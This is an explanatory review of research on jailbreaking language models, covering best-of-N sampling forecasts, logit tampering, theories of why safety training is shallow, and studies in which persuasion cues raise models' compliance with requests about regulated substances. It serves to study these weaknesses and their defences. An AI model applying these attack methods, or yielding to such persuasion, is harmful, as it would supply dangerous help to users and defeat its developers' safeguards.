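If every request had the same chance $p$ of getting a harmful answer, the share still unanswered after $N$ attempts would be $(1-p)^N$, which shrinks very fast. Real requests differ, and the decline is slower because the hardest requests determine how many remain unanswered after many attempts. Suppose one request has a 10 per cent chance per attempt and another has a 0.01 per cent chance. After 100 attempts, the first will almost certainly have succeeded and the second almost certainly not, so the expected success rate is about 50 per cent. If both requests had their average chance of about 5 per cent, the expected rate would be about 99 per cent.

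A forecast therefore depends on how the chance of success varies across requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unanswered after $N$ attempts then falls roughly as $N^{-c}$. If $c$ is 0.5, a hundred times as many attempts leave a tenth as many requests unanswered. Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

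Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law and proposes a model borrowed from the physics of glasses, in which a system sits in a trap until a random jolt carries it over a barrier. Here the trap is safe behaviour. Each attempt uses a slightly altered version of the request, and its chance of producing a harmful answer is

$$p = \min\left(1,\; e^{-A - E/T}\right)$$

The barrier $A$ is fixed for each request and does not depend on temperature. The barrier $E$ varies at random from one altered version of the request to the next, and a higher temperature makes it easier to cross. Five numbers describe a whole language model: the average and spread of $A$ across requests, the average and spread of a quantity that sets the typical size of $E$, and the correlation between the two.

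Under the trap model, no fixed power $c$ should fit, because the exponent should grow slowly with the number of attempts. A power law fitted to a short test should therefore underestimate the success of a long attack. Biroli fitted the five numbers using at most 100 altered versions of each request and predicted the outcome for up to 10,000. On two aligned Qwen2.5 models, the predicted share of unanswered requests was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 2 for Feng and colleagues' method.

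The trap model also predicted results at four temperatures that Biroli had not used for fitting. Its errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of a rule in which temperature acts on the whole barrier. The toy case nearly follows that rule, so temperature probably matters less in real models than in the toy case.

The fit is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the amount of harm. When people checked answers from one of the Qwen models, they agreed with only 14 per cent of the main automated judge's harmful labels. A stricter judge, with 79 per cent agreement, gave much lower success rates. Under its labels, up to 43 of the 400 requests never produced a harmful answer, but the trap model extrapolated just as well. The experiments covered open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. They altered the request at random as well as drawing new answers, so they do not test sampling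 alone.

Rare answers matter more once a model has many users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that many requests a model nearly always refuses still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. A one-in-a-million chance would probably never show up in a test of a few thousand requests, but it would produce about a thousand harmful answers in a billion requests. Their method uses the riskiest requests in a small sample to forecast how risky the riskiest requests in a larger one will be. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time.

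### When the model cannot write a refusal

Logit tampering goes further than changing the sampling rule because it alters the token scores themselves. *Strategic Deflection* (Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2025) describes it from the defender's side. An attacker with access to the logits can lower the scores of words that usually belong to refusals and raise the scores of words that signal agreement. A prefill ends after a few words, and the model may still refuse after that. Tampering can continue at every token, so it can block late refusals as well as early ones.

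Rachidy and colleagues therefore trained models to be safe without refusing. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o turn each of 100 harmful instructions into a harmless question on the same topic. A request for ways to steal from a museum, for example, became a question about how museums protect their valuables. For each instruction, they made one pair of answers for each of 34 agreeable phrases, which gave 3,400 pairs. Both answers in a pair began with the same phrase, but the preferred answer went on to address the harmless question and the rejected one addressed the original request.

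The shared phrase affects what the model can learn from a pair. Let $o$ be the phrase, and let $s$ and $h$ be the safe and harmful continuations. The preference part of the training objective depends on

$$\log \pi(o, s \mid x) - \log \pi(o, h \mid x) = \log \pi(s \mid x, o) - \log \pi(h \mid x, o)$$

The probability of the opening cancels out, so this part of the objective can't reward the model for refusing at the first token. It has to change what comes after an agreeable opening.

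The table shows results on 520 harmful requests, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The two middle columns give the attack success rate under logit tampering. The last column gives the percentage of answers containing a refusal phrase without tampering, before and after training.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Refusals without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 92.6 | 34.9 | 99.6 → 98.0 |
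| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 89.3 | 8.5 | 95.8 → 85.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 94.7 | 13.1 | 93.3 → 92.1 |

The models mostly kept their ordinary refusals and gained a second way to be safe. Rachidy and colleagues also trained Llama 2 with Qi and colleagues' method, which uses answers that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. This reduced the attack success rate only to 59.4 per cent, probably because the attack suppresses the refusals that the training teaches.

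Mistral's results before the new training show that a refusal phrase can be a poor sign that an answer is safe. Without any attack, 93.3 per cent of its answers contained a refusal phrase, but the judge marked 36.2 per cent of all its answers as harmful. At least 29 per cent must therefore have contained a refusal phrase and been marked harmful.

Deflection might itself be a learned pattern, in which the model follows an agreeable opening with a harmless version of the topic. The test attack also forced an opening much like those in the training data, which favours the defence. The results also depended heavily on the training method. When Rachidy and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 on the same pairs with DPO, the attack still succeeded 72.6 per cent of the time. Unlike DPO, their preferred method, contrastive preference optimisation, includes a term that directly raises the probability of the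 safe answer. They did not test whether this term caused the difference.

### Improbable or removed?

Researchers usually infer from these attacks that safety training makes harmful answers improbable but does not remove them, as the exact solution to the RLHF objective already implied. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call such training support-preserving. They argue that a filter that can examine only a limited number of candidate answers may then never reduce the rate of harm to zero. In their tests, a filter cut the rate for one 120-billion-parameter model from 24 to 9 per cent as it examined more candidates, but the improvement slowed while the rate was still well above zero. However, they used keywords to label answers, so some of the remaining answers counted as harmful could have been harmless ones that contained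 the wrong words.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, 2023) extends the concern to semantic attacks. Within its mathematical framework, if a behaviour still has any chance of occurring, some prompt can trigger it, and longer prompts can make the behaviour more likely.

The softmax gives every token some probability, so every language model has this property, however well trained. Even a program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a chance of about $10^{-470}$ of writing any particular 100-token text. "Not removed" describes that case as well as the 1.8 per cent in the toy example. We therefore learn little about a model's dispositions from a rare harmful sample or from a proof that one is possible.

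Observing no harmful samples is also weak evidence. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that ordinary sampling can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$, because both almost always give a count of zero. Even a probability of exactly zero doesn't show that training changed the model deeply, since top-p sampling removed compliance completely in the toy case without changing the model.

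The reply works against the bare claim that harmful answers remain possible, but it does not explain away the measured results, because those differ greatly between models that all use a softmax. Lin and colleagues also tested a model that had undergone latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to stay safe when its internal activations are disturbed. BOA found no harmful answers from this model under default sampling, and under top-k it found them for only 2.34 per cent of requests, or 3 of the 128. This model also gives every token some probability, so the softmax alone cannot account for a figure above 90 per cent on Llama 3.1. It is more informative to measure how likely the harmful answers are and how often an unlikely opening leads to one.

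## Why does safety training act mostly on the start of an answer?

The usual training objectives do not single out the opening of an answer, yet the aligned models that Qi and colleagues tested differed from their base models mainly over the first few tokens. Researchers disagree about why, and the fix depends on the cause. Better training examples should deepen shallow refusals if they come from gaps in the examples, but more of the same training won't help if they follow from the objective itself.

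### Habits in the data and the cost of change

The simplest explanation is that people who decline a request do so straight away. Qi and colleagues point out that a human writer would not naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse, so ordinary fine-tuning data lacks examples of this. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) calls the problem "refusal position bias". In its tests of six kinds of attack, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 refused 480 of 800 requests, and 478 of those refusals came within the first five tokens. Only 2 of the other 322 answers contained a later refusal. Late refusals were clearly rare, though some of the 320 answers without a refusal may have been harmless.

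In RLHF the model writes its own answers, so it doesn't have to copy this habit. But Qi and colleagues explain that a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so the reward model can rarely penalise what would come after one. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, add that the same opening earns a high reward on every harmful request, so the model can earn it without learning a separate refusal for each. That would explain why the models Qi and colleagues tested opened nearly all their refusals with the same few words.

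The penalty for drifting from the reference model may also favour small changes at the start. The KL divergence between two models' answers is a sum over positions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the reference model opens with a refusal 10 per cent of the time and always finishes a refusal it has begun. The smallest change that makes it refuse every time, measured by KL divergence from the reference model, is to raise that 10 per cent to 100 and leave everything else the same. The divergence is then $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats, all of it at the first token.

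However, the expectation in the formula covers only text that the trained model $\pi$ writes. If $\pi$ never writes a harmful opening, changes to how it would continue one don't add to the penalty. The penalty is therefore a better explanation of why training leaves the rest of a refusal alone than of why the model never learns to abandon a harmful answer.

Evidence from outside safety also suggests that the penalty is not essential. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. One version had no drift penalty, yet its predictions stayed almost the same as the base model's at more than 83 per cent of positions. The average difference was still largest near the start of the answer. Supervised fine-tuning changed much more of the answer, but its effects were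 also largest near the start. Because these models were trained on mathematics rather than refusal, this is only indirect evidence about safety training.

### Training pressure and the point where harm is settled

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that shallow alignment is the best solution to the usual objective, and not a sign of poor training. The argument assumes that training minimises

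$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{base}})$$

where $\mathrm{Harm}(y)$ scores a complete answer from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ sets how much harm counts against drift. The request is fixed, so the formula leaves it out.

Two quantities determine what training does at position $t$. One is the expected harm given the text so far, $h_t = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)\mid y_1,\dots,y_t]$, which averages over the ways the model might finish the answer. The other is the score function, $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})$, which gives, for each weight, how much a small increase in it would raise the log-probability of token $y_t$. Young proves that the gradient of expected harm is

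$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\;\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The covariance is taken over the possible choices of $y_t$. It is large when some choices lead to much more expected harm than others, and zero when they all lead to the same expected harm.

The proof writes the harm of an answer as its average plus the sum of the changes in expected harm at each token, $h_t - h_{t-1}$. Changes before position $t$ are already fixed when the model samples $y_t$, and later changes average to zero whichever token it samples. So only the change at position $t$ contributes to the gradient there.

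As an example, take an answer of two tokens. The first is compliant with probability $p$ and otherwise a refusal, and this alone decides whether the answer is harmful. The second is one of two harmless words. Let a separate logit control each choice. For the first logit, the score function is $1-p$ if the token is compliant and $-p$ if it is a refusal, so the covariance is

$$p\cdot 1\cdot(1-p) + (1-p)\cdot 0\cdot(-p) = p(1-p)$$

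With $p = 0.5$, the covariance at the first token is 0.25. At the second token, the expected harm is already 1 or 0 and neither word changes it, so the covariance is 0. Training therefore lowers the chance of a compliant opening but leaves the choice of second token as it was in the base model.

Young defines the harm horizon as the last position that can still affect the harm score. Training to reduce harm produces no gradient after that position. At earlier positions, the size of the gradient is limited by how much a token can still reveal about the eventual harm.

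The outcome is different if the model can still recover after a compliant first token. Suppose the second token then completes the harm with probability $q = 0.9$ and breaks off with probability 0.1. Expected harm is now $pq$, and the gradients for the two logits are $pq(1-p)$ and $pq(1-q)$. At $p = 0.5$ these are 0.225 and 0.045, so the second token receives some training signal. But once training has cut $p$ to 0.01, the second gradient is only 0.0009, a fiftieth of what it was. This expresses mathematically Qi and colleagues' point about RLHF, that a model that has learned to refuse at the first token rarely produces the compliant openings it would need to learn to recover at the second.

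Young's strongest conclusion is that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well the optimiser works. The exact solution to the RLHF objective shows how much this conclusion depends on an early horizon. That solution reweights complete answers by their reward, so the ideal model would break off a harmful answer more often than the reference model whenever breaking off scores higher than continuing, even after an opening it almost never writes. It would behave like the reference model there only if the scores were equal. In the example with recovery, perfect optimisation would therefore produce some depth, but a real training run would probably stop long before the weak second gradient had much effect.

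Young gives proofs but no experiments, and only experiments can show whether real answers have an early horizon. A short compliant opening makes harm predictable only because the model usually goes on to write the rest of the harmful answer.

To create a training signal at later positions, Young adds a term to the objective:

$$\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\big(1-P_\theta(y_t\in R\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

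Here $Q$ is a collection of harmful partial answers, and $R$ is a set of tokens, such as "Sorry", that signal a return to safe behaviour. The term penalises the model at each position for failing to make that return. The constant $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\gamma$, which is at most 1, can weaken it at later positions.

Beyond the harm horizon, training ideally raises the log-odds of a recovery token by $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$. If the base model would turn back with probability 0.01 and $\mu$ is 5, the probability rises to about 0.60 when $\gamma$ is 1. When $\gamma$ is 0.98, it is only about 0.02 by the hundredth token. Recovery also requires a larger shift where the base model almost never turns back. Raising a probability from one in a million to one half takes a log-odds increase of about 13.8.

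The new term rewards refusal words, so a model could satisfy it by learning the same habit of producing those words at every position in an answer. Extending safety training deeper into the answer in this way would make prefills less effective, but it would not show that the model had acquired a general disposition against harm.

### A refusal that continues by itself

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, by Lyu and colleagues, starts from the base model's autoregressive consistency, which is its tendency to continue in the direction its answer has already taken. In its strict form, for any small $\epsilon$ there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model gives the actual next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$. For example, once an answer has begun "I cannot fulfill your", the base model may already give "request" a probability close to 1, in which case training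 on "request" at that position changes the model very little.

The proof rests on a property of the softmax. Let $p_i$ be the probability of token $i$ and $z_j$ the logit of token $j$. The matrix $A$ of derivatives $\partial p_i/\partial z_j$ describes how far the probabilities move when the logits do, and it satisfies

$$\|A\|_F^2 \;\le\; 1-\sum_i p_i^2 \;\le\; 1-p_{\text{next}}^2 \;<\; 2\epsilon$$

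where $\|A\|_F^2$ is the sum of its squared entries and $p_{\text{next}}$ is the probability of the actual next token. The first inequality holds because the eigenvalues of $A$ all lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of their squares cannot exceed their sum. When one token has nearly all the probability, every entry of $A$ is therefore small. With two tokens at 50 per cent each, raising one logit by 0.1 moves that token to about 52.5 per cent. If it starts at 99 per cent, the same increase moves it only to about 99.1.

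The weights affect the probabilities only through the logits, so if the logits' sensitivity to the weights is at most $C$, the gradient of the late probabilities is below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. Lyu and colleagues use this to bound the later tokens' share of the training signal in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. In fine-tuning, the loss pushes up the correct token's logit with a gradient of size $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. That size is 0.98 for a refusal's first token with probability 0.02, and 0.01 for a later token with probability 0.99.

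Lyu and colleagues tested the assumption on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They measured the probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each actual next token. For both models and both kinds of answer, the average probability rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5, well below 1. They say this supports a "soft" version of the assumption, because ordinary language usually offers several good ways to continue.

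The gap matters for the proof because, at a probability of 0.5, $2\epsilon$ is at least 1. Every softmax already satisfies $\|A\|_F^2 < 1$, so the bound adds no information. An average push of 0.5 is also not negligible. A weaker version of the idea still holds if most of the remaining uncertainty is about wording. Qi and colleagues' base models, for example, rarely gave harmful answers after a full refusal opening. The later tokens of an example refusal may therefore teach the model much about how to phrase a refusal but little about whether to refuse.

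Another limitation of Lyu and colleagues' theorem about a full training run is that it caps the total distance the weights can travel. If the logits at the start of an answer are no more sensitive to the weights than the later ones, the cap restricts the opening too. In that case, keeping late changes within 0.05 would limit the change in any first-token probability to about 11 percentage points, too little to turn routine compliance into routine refusal. The theorem is therefore limited as evidence about real training, though the proposed mechanism remains plausible.

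### Signal decay and the base model's preferences

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue that safety training begins to change the whole answer but leaves the change incomplete at later positions. The preprint, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), gives two reasons. Later tokens depend on longer stretches of text, which should dilute their training signal. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the parameters that affect them should receive contributions from many terms of the loss.

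Neither reason is decisive for transformers, the usual design for language models. A transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, so a later token does not have a deeper computation to train. It also uses the same weights at every position, so extra gradient from later terms affects the computation at every position, not only the early ones. Qi and colleagues did measure larger gradients at the first few tokens, but during harmful fine-tuning that removed a model's refusals, not during the safety training that created them.

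As evidence, Bach and colleagues counted "base-favoured" tokens, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. They compared base Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmful requests with compliant openings and on ordinary instructions. At the first three positions, there were about 45 such tokens in the harmful cases and 30 in the ordinary ones. From the sixteenth position on, the counts were about 35 and 25. Most of the tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words. The two models come from different releases, which could account for some of the differences.

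The counts don't establish Bach and colleagues' interpretation of the later tokens as preferences that safety training failed to remove. Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the aligned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The second token is base-favoured because training suppressed it. A position that training left untouched would have no base-favoured tokens. The falling counts fit the general finding that the models differ less later in the answer, but they don't show whether a remaining difference is unfinished safety training or a change of style.

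### Where the explanations disagree

The proposed causes imply different predictions about where training will change a model and what would move those changes deeper into the answer.

| Proposed cause | Where changes should be largest | What should produce later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Habits in the examples | Where people usually refuse | Examples that refuse partway through |
| Drift penalty | Where the smallest change secures a refusal | A weaker penalty |
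| Settled harm (Young) | Where the harmfulness of the answer is still open | An objective that keeps harm open for longer or rewards recovery |
| Autoregressive consistency (Lyu and colleagues) | Where the base model cannot yet predict the training text | Training text that is hard to predict |
| Signal decay (Bach and colleagues) | At early positions, whatever the text | Extra training aimed at later positions |

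Models that reason before they answer are a useful test because their training moves the point at which they decide whether to refuse. In *ShallowDefend*, the effect of safety training peaks near a decision token that follows a written assessment. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models for safety, reports a large difference from the base model throughout the reasoning and the final answer. The difference is very small on general questions, so a change in overall style is unlikely to explain it.

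A signal that only decayed with position would not produce either pattern. Young's account fits *ShallowDefend* best, since the decision token determines most of what follows. Lyu and colleagues' account also fits if the base model cannot predict the assessment. The explanation from habits fits too, because the training examples place the decision later. The results therefore count against position alone as the cause, but they don't show which of the other explanations is correct.

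The remaining explanations can both be true, partly because they apply to different stages of training. Young's covariance describes training on answers that the model writes itself, as in RLHF. Lyu and colleagues analyse training on fixed answers, as in supervised fine-tuning and DPO. A model that goes through both stages could learn shallow refusals from the fixed answers and then get little training signal to deepen them during RLHF.

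Young also makes a prediction that researchers could check directly. Because a network uses the same weights at every position, training on the opening of an answer will also change the model's predictions later in the answer. Young expects these later changes to be irrelevant to safety, so deep in a harmful answer, the aligned model should differ from the base model but be no more likely to switch to a refusal. The accompanying proof shows only that changes beyond the horizon are uncorrelated with harm, which is true of any change there because the proof assumes that nothing beyond the horizon affects harm.

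Bach and colleagues almost eliminated successful prefills on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by lowering the scores of base-favoured tokens throughout the answer. This seems to conflict with the prediction, because the method exaggerates the differences between the aligned and base models, and exaggerating irrelevant differences should not help. However, the prefills were short, so the benefit may have come from positions close to the start.

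### When an answer turns harmful later

Lyu and colleagues also found that a model can produce harmful text even after a long stretch of refusal in the same answer. They counted an answer as harmful if the continuation contained no refusal phrase, which may overstate the amount of usable harm. But the result is hard to explain if the only weakness is that an attacker can skip the opening refusal, because these answers did open with one.

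Autoregressive consistency explains both this result and ordinary prefills. The model tends to continue what the text has most recently been doing, whether that is refusing or giving a harmful answer. The depth of safety training still matters, because without training at later positions, nothing would counter this tendency. But training a model to produce longer refusals would not be enough, because it would also need to learn to turn away from a harmful answer wherever one appears.

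The finding also challenges a common way of modelling refusals. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) represents generation as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities, and treats refusal as an absorbing state, which the model never leaves once it enters. This is a reasonable goal for training but too optimistic as a description of the models Lyu and colleagues tested.

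Whether a model refuses partway through an answer may depend more on the text just before that point than on how far into the answer it is. Training examples nearly always place a refusal directly after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that inserting this marker again partway through a harmful answer often makes a model refuse, particularly if the model was already well aligned. These models could still refuse late in an answer, but ordinary text did not prompt them to. This suggests that safety training ties refusal to a particular cue, as the output-pattern view would predict. It also means that a model's failure to stop is weak evidence that it has not detected the harm.

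### Limits of the theories

Young's results depend on a fixed and known measure of harm, but real training uses a reward model that makes mistakes. They cover a single answer, so they do not apply to a model that complies in one turn and refuses in the next. They also leave out methods that train a model's internal activations directly. Lyu and colleagues' analysis covers fine-tuning and DPO starting from the base model. Neither paper describes the full training sequence of a commercial system.

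The theories are even less help with semantic attacks, because neither explains why rewording a request can make a model choose a compliant opening, where safety training should have the most effect. Young analyses one fixed request at a time and notes that a model could be deeply aligned on the requests it saw in training but only shallowly aligned on new ones. Lyu and colleagues likewise take the requests in the training data as given.

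## Why do persuasion and reframing get past a refusal?

When rewording a request gets a model to comply, the new wording must have changed what the model computed before it began to answer. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations that have since become standard: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and stay safe all at once. These goals can conflict, and a request can be worded so that refusing it goes against the first two. For example, suppose a model has learned to answer completely and also to stay under fifty words. If a user asks for the full names of all the American presidents, the model has to break one rule, and if the user stresses completeness, it will probably give the long list. The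 model has learned the word limit, but other considerations can outweigh it.

Mismatched generalisation happens because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model can therefore be capable in settings where it never learned to refuse. Suppose developers use English examples to teach a model to list allergens at the top of every recipe. If it then writes a good recipe in Swahili and leaves the allergens out, it has learned a narrower rule than they intended.

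The first kind of failure is compatible with the value view, because a model with a real disposition to avoid harm could still have other goals that sometimes outweigh it, as people do. The second fits the output-pattern view better, because a general disposition against harm should carry over to new forms of the same request.

Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not solve either problem. The training objective trades safety against staying close to the original model at any model size. Greater ability can even worsen the second problem, since GPT-4 could follow requests in an encoding that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow, but had fewer safeguards for such requests. Attacks based on the two ideas worked on the leading models of early 2023, but the team had no access to those models' training and could confirm its explanations only indirectly.

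The exact solution to the RLHF objective helps to sort the possible causes. For a compliant answer $c$ and a refusal $d$, it gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(c\mid x)}{\pi^*(d\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(d\mid x)} + \frac{r(x,c)-r(x,d)}{\beta}$$

Rewording a request changes $x$, so it can change either term on the right. The first term describes how the reference model would continue the text, which partly reflects how people write. The second is the learned preference for refusing. That preference may weaken because helpfulness counts for more in the new wording, because training never covered such wording, or because the new context actually makes an answer appropriate.

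In an invented example, the reference model's odds of complying are 10 to 1, and the refusal's reward is $5\beta$ higher than the harmful answer's. The fine-tuned model then complies about 6 per cent of the time. A new wording that doubles the reference model's odds raises this to about 12 per cent, while one that halves the reward gap raises it to about 45 per cent. An observer who sees only the answers can't tell which of the two changed.

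### Testing seven kinds of persuasion

Psychologists have long studied which cues make people agree to a request. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, PNAS, 2026) tested whether the same cues work on language models. The study used the seven principles of persuasion developed by psychologist Robert Cialdini, who was part of the team, and covered three models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

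Every conversation asked for help making one of six regulated substances. For each principle, the team wrote two prompts of similar length, tone and context, one with the persuasive cue and a control without it. It ran 500 conversations for every combination of the three models, six substances, seven principles and two prompt types, or 126,000 in total. Another model graded each answer as no, partial or full compliance, and its grades correlated at about 0.73 with human raters' grades. The published rates seem to include partial compliance, since *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) describes them as compliance "in some capacity".

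Overall, the models complied with 35.3 per cent of the control prompts and 51.3 per cent of the persuasive ones. Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The table gives the percentages for each principle. The last two columns, included for comparison, come from a pilot in *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025). They show how often GPT-4o mini, an older model that does not reason before answering, complied with a request about one regulated drug.

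| Principle | What it appeals to | 2026 control | 2026 persuasion | Pilot control | Pilot persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Deference to experts | 25 | 35 | 4.7 | 95.2 |
| Commitment | Consistency with an earlier act | 47 | 83 | 0.7 | 100.0 |
| Liking | Praise and friendliness | 19 | 26 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| Reciprocity | Returning a favour | 24 | 31 | 85.4 | 92.3 |
| Scarcity | Limited time or supply | 54 | 63 | 47.9 | 77.0 |
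| Social proof | What others do | 57 | 76 | 1.0 | 17.5 |
| Unity | Shared identity | 23 | 45 | 29.6 | 54.2 |

The pilot had 28,000 conversations, half of them about this drug and half asking the model to insult the user. Compliance across both requests rose from 33.3 to 72.0 per cent. When the team added more insults and drugs, the average effect fell from 39 to 28 percentage points, which was still well above the 16 points in the main study.

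Meincke and colleagues attribute the smaller effect in the main study partly to the newer models' resistance and partly to the pilot's easier request, the insult. The second reason is doubtful, because persuasion in the pilot raised compliance by 39 points for the insult and 38 for the drug request, and control prompts got compliance less often for the insult. The newer models' reasoning sometimes mentioned that the user was trying to flatter them, which fits the first reason, but persuasion still increased their compliance.

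### How firm were the refusals?

The team chose its six substances from a "calibrated band" of requests that the models neither always refused nor always answered. This makes sense for detecting an effect, because a rate of 0 or 100 per cent leaves little room for one. But the study's 16-point average may not apply to requests that the models consistently refuse.

Raising compliance from 35.3 to 51.3 per cent multiplies the odds of compliance by about 1.9. If persuasion had the same effect on a request that a model answers once in 1,000 tries, the rate would rise only to about 2 in 1,000. Nobody knows whether persuasion multiplies the odds by the same amount at every starting rate, and the evidence from low starting rates is mixed. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that for one substance, the unity prompt raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from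 6 to 66 per cent. But in a small follow-up to the pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion raised compliance in only about half of the cases, and in the rest the model already complied nearly always or nearly never. Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, found that sustained argument often overcame refusals on some topics but hardly ever on the topic where refusals were firmest.

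A low compliance rate on a single prompt is weak evidence that a model firmly refuses the request behind it. In the pilot's commitment test, compliance with a drug request went from 0.7 to 100 per cent. But the same model answered the same request 99.9 per cent of the time in the control prompt for liking, even though that prompt made no attempt to persuade it. The model's refusal was therefore firm only in one wording of the request.

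Wording also had a large effect in the main study. The models and substances were the same for every principle, but compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19 to 57 per cent. That 38-point spread is slightly larger than the biggest effect of persuasion. In the published examples, the control for commitment is just the question itself, and it got 47 per cent compliance, more than the persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity. Unity nearly doubled compliance relative to its own control, but perhaps only by offsetting a drop caused by the surrounding scene.

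The matched pairs show that social cues affect the answer when the rest of the prompt stays the same. They don't show that a persuasive prompt works better than a plain one, or which principle is strongest, and Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles. *In other words*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that little research has examined how much such changes in wording affect tests of alignment.

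### Persuasion or consistency?

Commitment had the largest effect in the main study, but the result is hard to interpret because, unlike the other principles, commitment adds more than a social cue. In the persuasive version, the model first answers an easier request of the same kind, and its answer is still in the context when the objectionable request arrives. The control contains no earlier example of the model complying.

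People who have done a small favour may agree to a larger one because they want to be consistent. A language model could behave the same way without a social motive, by continuing a pattern already in the text, which is called autoregressive consistency. Part of the study's largest effect may therefore come from autoregressive consistency rather than persuasion. This is an interpretation, because the experiment did not separate the two. It also doesn't explain all the results, since the other six principles raised compliance by about 12 points on average.

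A better control would keep the earlier exchange but present it as a conversation between other people. The effect should persist if it came only from the pattern in the text, but shrink if it depended on the model's own earlier commitment.

The closest existing evidence is from Jordan (2026), *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. The door-in-the-face technique starts with a request so large that the other person refuses it, then moves to a smaller one. Jordan tried it on nine commercial models with 60 questions, each asking for one critical opinion about a class of real institutions. The conversations for each question all ended with that question and differed only in the earlier turn.

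| Model | Asked directly | After answering a harmless question | After refusing a larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Answering a harmless factual question first reduced the share of answers that complied in all nine models, by an average of 17.8 percentage points. An earlier helpful answer is therefore not enough to produce the commitment effect. The earlier answer may have to be the same kind of act as the later one. A model that has just given neutral facts might continue in that style and decline to give an opinion.

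An earlier refusal had opposite effects in different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost stopped complying, as we would expect if models simply stayed consistent with their earlier refusals, while Opus 5 complied more than twice as often. Jordan suggests that models stay consistent only within the scope of what they refused. A model that has declined to rank institutions as a matter of objective fact can still offer a tentative opinion without contradicting itself. That might explain Opus 5's result, but it doesn't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't make the same distinction.

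Jordan also tried refusals on unrelated topics. These raised compliance in only two of the nine models, both versions of Opus, and significantly lowered it in five. In every model, compliance was higher after a refusal of the larger version of the same request than after an unrelated refusal. So the relation between the two requests matters in all nine models, but the effect of a refusal by itself depends on the model.

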